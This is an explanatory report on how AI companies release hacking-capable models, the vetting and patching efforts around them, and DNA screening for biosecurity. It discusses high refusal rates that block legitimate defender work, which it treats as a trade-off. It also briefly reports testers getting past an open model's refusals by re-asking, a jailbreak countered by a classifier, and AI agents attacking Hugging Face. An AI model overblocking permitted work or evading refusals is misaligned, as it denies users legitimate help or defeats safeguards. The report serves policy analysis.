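Open release is best for defenders whom no company would vet. A hospital anywhere in the world could run the model on its own computers without sending its code to anyone else. But attackers could run it too, and the developer can't undo the release. The case for open release is stronger when a model is no longer among the best, because attackers then already have something as good. AISI found that the leading open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. AISI added that this result doesn't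 indicate whether open-weight models will catch up as quickly with the jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Releasing a model publicly while blocking suspected hacking requests gives ordinary programmers most of what they want. But developers also end up blocking a lot of legitimate work, because a request to find vulnerabilities in code looks the same whether or not the person asking owns the code. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models.

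Vetted access avoids this problem by checking who is asking. It matters most to penetration testers, whom companies pay to try to break into their systems. But vetting delays access and excludes some people, and the developer ends up choosing whose defences improve first.

Withholding the model prevents misuse by outsiders, but it also leaves every defender without it. It doesn't prevent accidents inside the company, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI hadn't released.

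### What Anthropic and OpenAI chose

Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, 2026, after a 24-hour review of whether it might damage the company's own systems. In April, Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to a small number of vetted partners that maintain important software, on condition that they used it only for cybersecurity. According to a footnote in Anthropic's system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy didn't require this restriction, so Anthropic could have reversed the most cautious release decision in its history without breaking any of its own rules.

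Anthropic changed course in June and released a Mythos-level model, Fable 5, to the public. Less than three months earlier, it had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that, after the American government intervened in June, Fable 5 returned with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak behind the dispute in more than 99% of cases. That is a good result against one technique, but it doesn't show how well the classifier would block others.

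Since then Anthropic has loosened the blocking. In early use, Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1. It still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and passes those requests to the older Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before. This could well be true, since most blocked requests are harmless and a more accurate classifier can stop blocking many of them without letting more attackers through. Outsiders can't confirm it from the number of blocks, because they would need to know how many dangerous requests each version misses.

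OpenAI at first took the opposite position. In April, the month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) argued against limiting such models to a very small number of partners. It reasoned that attackers won't wait, that existing models already help them, and that AI hacking ability will spread whatever the leading American companies do. It argued that the country would be safer if many trusted defenders got good tools quickly, with stricter checks for more powerful ones.

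OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies are now closer together than their arguments were in April. In September OpenAI offered the most advanced hacking abilities of its Astra model only to a small group of testers, which is much closer to what Anthropic had done in April. Ordinary users would get Astra with safeguards that could interrupt legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that this included long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic moved the other way in October, when its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three levels of access to Mythos. Any security team can apply for the level that suits its work.

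### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

OpenAI's programme for vetted users, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak Access, has had two levels since August 2026. Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Red is for people who attack systems with permission, such as penetration testers. OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations by September. The table shows what each level provided in November, according to OpenAI.

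| Access | GPT-6 Sol and older general models | Astra and GPT-6.2 models | Specialised cyber models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | None |
| Blue | Fewer refusals | Standard safeguards | None |
| Red | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals | GPT-5.6-Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

When OpenAI announced Astra's restrictions, it said that Blue users would get access for advanced security work after the first testers. In November, Blue users still had the same safeguards on Astra as the public, and OpenAI said it was working on giving them that access. A hospital security team with Blue access can therefore use either an older, more permissive model or Astra with the public's safeguards.

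Blue also does less than its description suggests. It removes the automated screening around the model, but the model is still trained to refuse, so Blue users get barely more help with advanced requests than the public does. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports results on a set of such requests, including some for chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with public access and 2.0% with Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available only to Red users, completed 95.0%.

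These percentages measure willingness, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that the specialised model isn't always more capable. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym but worse on a test of finding and reporting flaws, because some of its reports were shorter and less detailed. Red access to GPT-5.6-Cyber mainly lets users get help with tasks that the general model would refuse.

### What vetting can prove

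An individual who wants Blue access must be an adult with a paid account, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Organisations describe their security work and intended uses. OpenAI then decides, and neither a contract nor a completed checklist guarantees approval. GPT-6 Cyber has further conditions. For example, an approved organisation's software must connect to the model from internet addresses on an agreed list.

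An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, and it gives investigators a person to look for. A physical security key stops a thief who has only a password from logging in. But neither shows what the applicant intends to do, or whether the owner of the network they are testing, such as a hospital, has agreed to the test. OpenAI requires users to get explicit permission from the owner of any system they test, and it relies on legal declarations and monitoring to enforce this.

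An approved organisation also decides which of its employees can use the programme. If each of the 2,000 organisations gave access to 20 people, 40,000 people chosen by their employers would have it. One of them could be dishonest or careless, or could lose control of a computer that is already signed in.

Someone who could never pass vetting can get around the checks by buying access from someone who has. OpenAI forbids customers to resell access, share it with outsiders or build it into products for their own customers. To enforce this, the developer has to notice when an account is serving outsiders. That is difficult at Red level, because an honest penetration tester may work on a different client's network every week, and everything they ask for looks like an attack.

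Monitoring requires records that some defenders don't want to hand over. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a Korean summary of Anthropic's October announcement, says participants must let Anthropic retain their data. This is reasonable, since the company can't investigate misuse it has no record of. But a hospital's supplier may hesitate to let another company store a description of its unrepaired flaws.

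The rules exclude some people who do useful work. In August OpenAI said that approved individuals could have either level, Blue or Red. By November individuals could apply only for Blue, though a few had Red as an exception. Anthropic accepts individual researchers at its lowest level, but requires an organisation for penetration testing. Independent researchers find many serious flaws, and these rules push them to join an employer or use older models. Until October, Anthropic also restricted access by country, offering Mythos 5.1 only to certain verified organisations in the United States.

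Losing access can be as serious as never getting it. OpenAI's April plan lists ways the company can respond to increased risk, including smaller quotas, repeated identity checks, and removing access where it detects abuse. OpenAI reportedly withdrew access from some researchers in August 2026, but outsiders can't judge whether that was good enforcement or a mistake without knowing the reasons. OpenAI's overview of the programme explains how to report a wrongly blocked request but doesn't describe any appeal for someone who has lost access altogether.

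For small organisations, a lack of expertise is a larger obstacle than getting approval. A regional hospital may have nobody who can tell a serious finding from a trivial one. OpenAI addresses this through the partner scheme described in its *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026), under which security firms such as IBM, CrowdStrike and NCC Group use the models on behalf of clients, who don't get direct access. OpenAI has also promised $1 billion of subsidised access over six months for local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and others, according to its *Daybreak*. Anthropic offers a narrower route, in which business customers can have Mythos 5.2 scan their code through its Claude Security product without joining the vetted programme.

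This arrangement is probably best for most hospitals, because they need the repairs more than they need the model. But it concentrates risk, because a security firm with hundreds of clients has a legitimate reason to probe all their networks. A thief who took over the firm's account could do a lot of harm before anyone became suspicious.

### Keeping the model from being stolen

All these rules depend on the developer having the only copy of the model. Someone who stole Astra's weights, the trained parameters, wouldn't need an account or a security key, and OpenAI would have no more control over the thief than over the user of an open-weight model. A stolen login is less serious because the developer can revoke it, as Anthropic did in April after contractors obtained a key to Mythos Preview.

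In its plan, OpenAI says it is reducing the risk from its own staff by limiting employees to the systems they need, recording what they do with sensitive ones and looking for unusual behaviour. It also has outside organisations test its security. In August, when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, OpenAI added encryption and other protections for the model's weights, and restricted the model's access to networks and tools during testing. It also promised to recommend security measures to outside testers, because other people could gain access to a dangerous model through anyone able to run it.

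A competitor can also copy some of a model's ability without breaking in, by training another model on its answers. Vetted accounts are especially useful for this because they give access to answers that the public version refuses to give.

Both companies had security breaches or scares in October 2026, though neither is known to have lost any weights. The security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but no weights, source code or conversations, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026). The company accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of its bug bounty. Cathedral replied that it had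 followed research standards.

The other case involved an insider. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026) reports that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on October 9, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights.

A developer should protect model weights far better than salary records, so Cathedral's success is weak evidence that anyone could steal Mythos. It is stronger evidence that a determined attacker can get a foothold in the company, and internal messages could help such an attacker plan the next step. Unlike Cathedral, a startup that made its intrusion public, a foreign intelligence service would take more time and keep its intrusion secret. The assurances that no weights were taken come from the two companies themselves.

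## Fixing software before attackers have the same models

Even if nobody steals Mythos, attackers will eventually be able to download a model that is equally good at hacking. OpenAI calls the time before that happens the "defender's window", because during it defenders have better AI than most attackers.

### How long the window lasts

The best open-weight models give the clearest estimate of how long defenders have before attackers get models of the same ability. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best of them at cybersecurity on October 16, 2026, and it was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The gap in general ability looks smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated in December that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind. But he compared it with publicly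 available closed models, whereas Epoch AI's cybersecurity index has included restricted ones such as Mythos Preview.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7. By Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag, the window for that level of hacking ability closes between early October and early November, so it has probably just closed. A three-month lag would have closed it in July. Both dates assume that other developers can repeat Anthropic's jump as quickly as they matched earlier, smaller improvements. They had not repeated it by June. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. GLM-5.3's score in October matched the best closed models of mid-March to mid-April, a period that spans the Mythos announcement. The score therefore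 doesn't show whether GLM-5.3 gives attackers something close to Mythos Preview or only something close to the models before it.

Most defenders had much less than six months. Anthropic's partners could start in April, but a regional hospital had no comparable model until June, when the public version came out with hacking requests blocked. OpenAI didn't begin offering large subsidies until September.

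Attackers also don't need the best model if a weaker one is cheap enough. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt to take over a simulated company network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the others, but at that price an attacker can afford to try thousands of networks even if nearly every attempt fails. The model occasionally refused one of AISI's smaller hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

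### More attacks since September

Reports of AI-assisted attacks rose at about the time these estimates would predict. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. Many probably involved AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). On December 5 the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

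The timing doesn't prove that open-weight models caused the rise by catching up with Mythos. The NCSC said attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. It found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Weaker models may be enough for such attacks. Lawfare describes freely available models as already extremely useful for several kinds of attack. However, security researchers at Cisco Talos still saw an "artificial buffer zone" in the second quarter of 2026, in which AI had become very good at finding flaws but the damage hadn't caught up. If that zone has ended, cheaper tools, resold accounts and better models could all have contributed.

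### From a flaw to an installed patch

To repair a flaw, someone has to find it, confirm that it is real and report it privately to the people who maintain the software. They write a patch and test that it fixes the flaw without breaking anything else. Then every organisation that uses the software has to install the patch. AI has made finding flaws much faster, but a hospital, for example, still has to choose a night when its records system can be offline for the installation.

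The slowest step limits how fast the whole process can go. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI tools find 10,000 serious flaws a month and maintainers fix 2,000. After six months, 48,000 known flaws are still open. If the tools found 20,000 a month and maintainers still fixed 2,000, the backlog would be 108,000. If the tools found 10,000 a month but maintainers fixed 4,000, it would be 36,000.

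A backlog of unrepaired flaws becomes dangerous when attackers' models can find the same flaws or someone steals the list. Until then, a hospital is no less safe than before, because the flaws already existed. Maintainers can reduce the danger by first repairing the flaws attackers could realistically use. If only 1,500 of each month's 10,000 flaws were usable, and maintainers knew which ones, 2,000 repairs a month would be enough. Microsoft's *From capability to responsibility* recommends this order of repair and warns against assuming that more findings automatically mean better security.

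A patch also shows attackers where to look. They can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw, which used to require scarce expertise. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, and the model built working exploits for eight of them on its own. Working from 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, it also produced eight exploit chains that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

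Open-weight models can also do some of this. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could produce one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, by starting from fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users. A browser that updates itself may be exposed for only a few days, but a hospital device that needs a visit from the manufacturer can be exposed for months after the patch has made it easier to attack.

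### What Project Glasswing found

Large companies have repaired a lot of their own software with these models. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity, mostly in their own code. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Its staff thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

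Firefox is the best-documented success. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one release while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two releases earlier. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) gives equal prominence to the model and to the team's better methods for steering models, running them at scale and filtering out noise. A project with the same model but fewer engineers would therefore probably find and fix fewer flaws.

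Other software makers were also disclosing far more flaws than before. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 serious flaws in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. (A CVE is an entry in the standard public catalogue of known flaws.) Microsoft's September release fixed about 972 flaws, a record for the company, according to SC Media's *It’s More Secure When It’s Disabled*. As in the spring, some of the increase is probably due to people searching harder.

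Open-source software was much harder to repair, since volunteers maintain a lot of it. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. By late May, Mythos Preview had found 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those and confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were as serious as the model had rated them. One confirmed flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use, and would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website.

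By then, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Anthropic said a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but the project had begun only six weeks earlier, so that average can hardly have included the slow cases.

### How much maintainers have patched

Anthropic expected many more patches as its 90-day deadlines approached. It publishes its progress in a dashboard of totals and a ledger of individual flaws, but the two don't match, as Garrity (2026) pointed out in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, and he suspected from the start that the project was partly marketing. The table combines his counts with those in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing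 Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) and two EconoTimes reports, *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

| Anthropic's open-source findings | Late August to early September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by people | 5,008 | 6,376 |
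| Confirmed as real | 4,576 | 6,009 |
| Duplicates, in the ledger | 2 | 1,670 |
| Withdrawn, in the ledger | 245 | 419 |
| Fixed, in the ledger | 202 | 217 |
| Patched, in Anthropic's totals | 421 | 629 |

VulnCheck calls 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings "a staggering failure". That is too harsh, because people had reviewed only a sixth of the findings and maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't heard about. VulnCheck also emphasizes the 15 fixes added in two months, but the ledger is probably out of date. Anthropic's totals rose by about 200 over roughly the same period, and VulnCheck's own search of public records found 442 CVEs that it could attribute to Anthropic, twice as many as the ledger lists as fixed.

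Even by the most favourable count, maintainers have patched only 629 of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic lists as reported to them, or about one in eight. In May the share was about one in seven, though that figure covered only serious flaws. VulnCheck suspects that a software error inflates the 5,087, in which case maintainers have patched a larger share. After the May update, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained about the low number of patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he found something "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without the details. Anthropic's records have become more detailed since then, but outsiders still can't use them to work out how many flaws remain open.

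The findings are mostly real but often less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. By November, reviewers had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Volunteers who trust Claude's ratings will spend time on flaws that could have waited.

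VulnCheck knows of only two of the 442 CVEs that attackers have exploited. It takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. That may be right, but the number could also be low because defenders fixed the flaws in time.

### Moving the queue

In June Anthropic said it would gradually shift its help from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them and deploying the patches. Four months later it still couldn't review its findings fast enough. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that regularly scans projects that sign up and sends the results directly to their maintainers.

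This gets findings to maintainers sooner, but the maintainers now have to check them. Curl is a data-transfer library whose lead maintainer had been unimpressed by Mythos Preview. Its developers rejected 19 of the 34 published reports they received this way, confirmed six as low-severity flaws, and hadn't yet assessed the other nine. VulnCheck uses this result to question Anthropic's 94.2% figure, but that figure describes findings that people had chosen and reviewed, and nobody had reviewed the curl reports beforehand. The curl result does show how much work the reviewers had been doing. A project with paid security staff can take on this work, but a volunteer working alone may stop reading the reports.

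Companies that scan their own code can fix the flaws they find without asking anyone else. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Security, business customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, a weaker model than Mythos Preview. Being able to make the fixes themselves seems to have mattered more than the quality of the model.

Researchers who report a flaw privately usually promise to keep it secret for 90 days so that the maintainers can repair it. In November, *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cut Anthropic's own period to 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't reply, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch exists, it will wait 30 days instead of 45 before publishing the full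 technical details.

Anthropic favors a shorter deadline because if one model can find a flaw, another soon will, so keeping the flaw secret protects users less. A shorter deadline also gives a slow supplier a reason to hurry. The company says flaws are being found again by others more often. The 1,670 duplicates in its ledger may be evidence of that, depending on how many were flaws that someone else had found first.

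However, the deadline puts pressure on maintainers who were already asking for more time, and if they miss it, attackers will learn about an unpatched flaw when it is published. Anthropic promises to send a patch or workaround where it can, and to agree on longer timetables for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update. These exceptions will matter a lot to hospitals. The policy would work better if Anthropic first showed that it could get most of its existing reports fixed. It is now giving maintainers another 30 days to fix serious flaws that have already passed the old deadline.

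### A billion dollars of credit

OpenAI has concentrated on organisations that run essential services. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), it promised $1 billion of subsidised access, with priority for water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. The offer began in the United States, and OpenAI said it would extend it to partner countries within weeks.

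Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* explains that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, so a water utility can't spend it as it likes. OpenAI itself advertises "Daybreak credits", and supplying them probably costs it less than their list price. OpenAI wants recipients to use the credits within six months of the September launch, so by early March 2027. A deadline makes sense if defenders have little time before attackers get the same models, but a small utility may need those six months to get approval, train its staff and schedule the first repairs. After that it will need either more credit or a budget to continue.

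OpenAI is also paying for some hands-on help through a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supports thousands of American public bodies, including hospitals and schools. The pilot combines access to the models with training in how to check findings, rank them and coordinate repairs. OpenAI hasn't said how many organisations are in the first group. It has said that the utilities at a meeting in September serve more than half the American population, but Help Net Security points out that this figure is based on attendance at the meeting.

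The launch announcement reports results only from a smaller offer of up to $1 million to utilities and states after attacks on water systems. OpenAI says the recipients found problems, wrote patches and confirmed them without interrupting the water supply, but it doesn't say how many utilities took part or how many repairs they made. A fair test of the larger programme would be how many confirmed flaws the recipients fix and how quickly, because OpenAI could hand out the full $1 billion in credit without making water systems safer.

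Credit also doesn't provide staff who understand the physical systems being protected, such as pumping stations. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* notes that many operators need more of these staff. Utilities also often run equipment whose software belongs to the manufacturer, so even when a finding is correct, they may have to wait for the manufacturer to release a patch.

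### Proving that a flaw can't occur

Scanning can find flaws in a program but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can rule out some kinds of flaw. An engineer states a property in mathematical language, for example that the program never reads memory it shouldn't. Someone then writes a proof that the code always has that property, and a separate program checks every step. The check is the same whoever wrote the proof, so a hospital's software supplier can rely on a proof written by an AI model without trusting the model.

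Such proofs used to take too much expert labour for ordinary software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after patching bugs it found. Anthropic describes the work in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

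The proofs cover only the properties someone chose to state, under the stated conditions. For one library, used with a type of chip called RISC-V, they show that certain test programs can't crash with a memory error, as long as the programs do one thing at a time and inputs stay within a set size. The library could still have a flaw outside those limits, such as accepting a wrong password. But attackers often get into software through memory errors, and once a proof is in place, nobody has to search that code for them again until the code changes. This makes formal verification especially attractive for small libraries that thousands of other programs use.

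### What the companies ask of everyone else

On August 27, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported. Their open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, asks every organisation to treat cyber defence as an emergency second only to critical operations, fix its most dangerous weaknesses first, and put other protections around systems it can't patch without interrupting essential services. The signatories also want security companies to help operators install tools and to measure success by how many organisations they protect, how fast they contain attacks and whether the fixes work.

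Governments should fund cyber defence for organisations that lack staff and money, share intelligence, give hospitals and water utilities access to capable AI, and penalise attackers. The AI companies should provide access, training, hands-on help and "significant funding", report flaws privately, and share their tools.

The advice is mostly sound, but the letter contains no deadlines or sums of money, so nobody can check later whether a signatory kept its word. CPO Magazine quotes Donald McFarlane, an adviser to the security firm Xcape, who sees a little of "industry identifies an emergency; government buys industry's solution" in it. He expects companies that believe in the danger to commit substantial resources of their own before asking taxpayers for more. OpenAI's $1 billion came a week later and partly meets that expectation, though giving credit for its own products is also a way to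 win customers.

Anthropic made more specific proposals to the American government in June. It wants the national cybersecurity agency to be able to handle 10 to 100 times as many reported flaws as today, with a turnaround of under seven days. This addresses the right problem but would be very hard to do. Anthropic's own programme got through about 20 findings a day between late August and early November, even with help from several outside firms. Anthropic also proposes binding rules on how often operators of critical infrastructure must install patches, adjusted to what each sector can manage, and funding for AI tools that write and test the patches.

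Other proposals are for cases where patches come too late or not at all. Manufacturers would have to publish the date they will stop supporting a product, and public money would help operators isolate or replace equipment that no longer gets updates. The government would advise organisations on dividing their networks so that an intruder can't move from one machine to the next. It would also stockpile the controllers and protective relays that run power grids and waterworks, because an attack could destroy many at once and replacements can take a long time to arrive. Anthropic doesn't estimate what any of this would cost. The stockpile is the least likely to happen without public money, since no single utility has much reason to store spare parts for the whole country.

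### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* makes the most optimistic case, arguing that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively." (A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the maintainers know about it.) Software makers used to accept that they couldn't find every flaw, so they tried to make attacks too expensive for anyone without an almost unlimited budget. Defenders do have some advantages. They can search their own source code before releasing it, and one repair protects every user who installs it, while an attacker has to search again after each repair.

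Defenders' advantage depends on them running out of flaws to find, and Mozilla's scans with Mythos 5.2 suggest that Firefox still has more. Each better model may find flaws that earlier ones missed, at least for a while, and attackers will eventually have that model too.

Whether AI helps defenders or attackers more seems to depend less on the model than on who can change the software. Defenders probably gain more where one organisation writes the code, employs people to repair it and can update every copy, as Mozilla can. The advantage probably goes to attackers where volunteers write the code, a manufacturer builds it into a device and a hospital has to keep the device running for 15 years. The hospital can't do much about how the code is written or built into the device, but it can require a second proof of identity at login, limit what each account can reach, keep good logs and take old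 devices off the internet. These measures help even when a patch is late.

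## Building defences against engineered disease

Some defences against disease, like software patches, work whichever AI model an attacker used. A company that blocks dangerous requests prevents misuse of only its own models, but a respirator protects a nurse even if the attacker used an open-weight model or no AI at all.

Developers favour defences that work against any pathogen. Zaremba writes that the OpenAI Foundation will give these priority because AI could help people create a wide range of biological threats. A stockpiled vaccine protects only against the diseases its buyers anticipated, so an attacker can choose a different one. Cleaning the air also removes germs nobody has identified yet. DNA screening is the main exception, since it still depends mostly on lists of known dangers.

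### Checking orders for synthetic DNA

Researchers who need a piece of DNA usually send the sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories have a benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA on site. An attacker who can't get a pathogen elsewhere may need such a company or machine, so both are good places for a check.

A careful supplier screens the order and confirms who the customer is. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* explains that most screening software compares the ordered sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If the software finds a match, the supplier asks why the customer needs the material. A vaccine laboratory can answer easily, but a stranger with no institution usually can't.

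AI makes screening harder because design tools can change a sequence while preserving its function. Horvitz (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, tested four screening programs on AI-altered versions of dangerous proteins that had been cut into short pieces. Two of the programs reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA, and upgrades improved the other two. This is encouraging, but all four programs had recently received patches against AI redesign, so the result doesn't show how well older software would perform.

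Good screening software also doesn't help if a supplier never runs it or ignores its alarms. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out targets for 2030 on behalf of the funder Sentinel Bio. More than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Another aim is to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers would let a dangerous order through, which limits how much anyone can publish about suppliers' failures.

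Google DeepMind has built a prototype called SynthID Bio, which puts a hidden mark in proteins designed with AI. The mark doesn't impair how the proteins work, according to *Innovation Enables Responsibility* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that also works on biological threats. An attacker can use a design tool that doesn't add the mark, so the mark will probably be more useful for clearing honest orders than for catching dishonest ones.

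### The rules on screening

Nucleic acid screening in the United States began as a voluntary practice. Scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis in 2002, and by the mid-2000s private organisations had developed screening software for suppliers (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*).

NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes a policy that the White House issued on November 5, 2026. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check who is buying, report any order that the software flags, and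 keep their records for at least eight years. The machines they sell must not run any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals, who include the people a government should worry about most. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of *Science*'s reporting, describes other gaps. Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that an attacker could split an order among suppliers into pieces too short to need screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't apply to benchtop machines already in use, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without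 ordering synthetic DNA. NIST has to do much of the work quickly and isn't guaranteed enough money. Even so, Esvelt thinks the policy will make misuse harder.

Congress could close the largest gap by extending the rules to every supplier. The US Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in January, would require the Commerce Department to write binding rules, and the House has a similar bill. In June, scientists, national security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The large American suppliers also want a law. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2026), many leading firms already meet the Senate bill's standards but compete with firms that skip the expense.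 NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the term that begins in January 2027.

The European Commission has included screening in a biotechnology bill, according to a January summary by the American advocacy group ARI (2026). The requirement will bind suppliers only after the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Britain's 2024 guidance relied on suppliers to comply voluntarily. At least for now, American rules may matter more in both places than local ones. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt American standards without a treaty.

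### Finding an outbreak nobody was looking for

Ordinary disease surveillance tests for specific germs, so it can miss an engineered one. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, such as sewage or a nasal swab. Software sorts the fragments, sets aside those it identifies as harmless, and flags any that look engineered or otherwise worrying so that people can examine them. Wastewater sampling covers a whole city cheaply because nobody has to visit a doctor, while nasal swabs come directly from where respiratory viruses infect the body.

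SecureBio's *Building a three day early warning* reports that this kind of detection works but is too slow. SecureBio needs fourteen days to turn a sample into a result that officials could act on, and it aims to cut this to three within a year. Most of the improvement should come from faster transport, automated sample preparation and better use of computers. SecureBio's laboratory can already process more than 80 samples a week but has run well below that because sequencing supplies are expensive.

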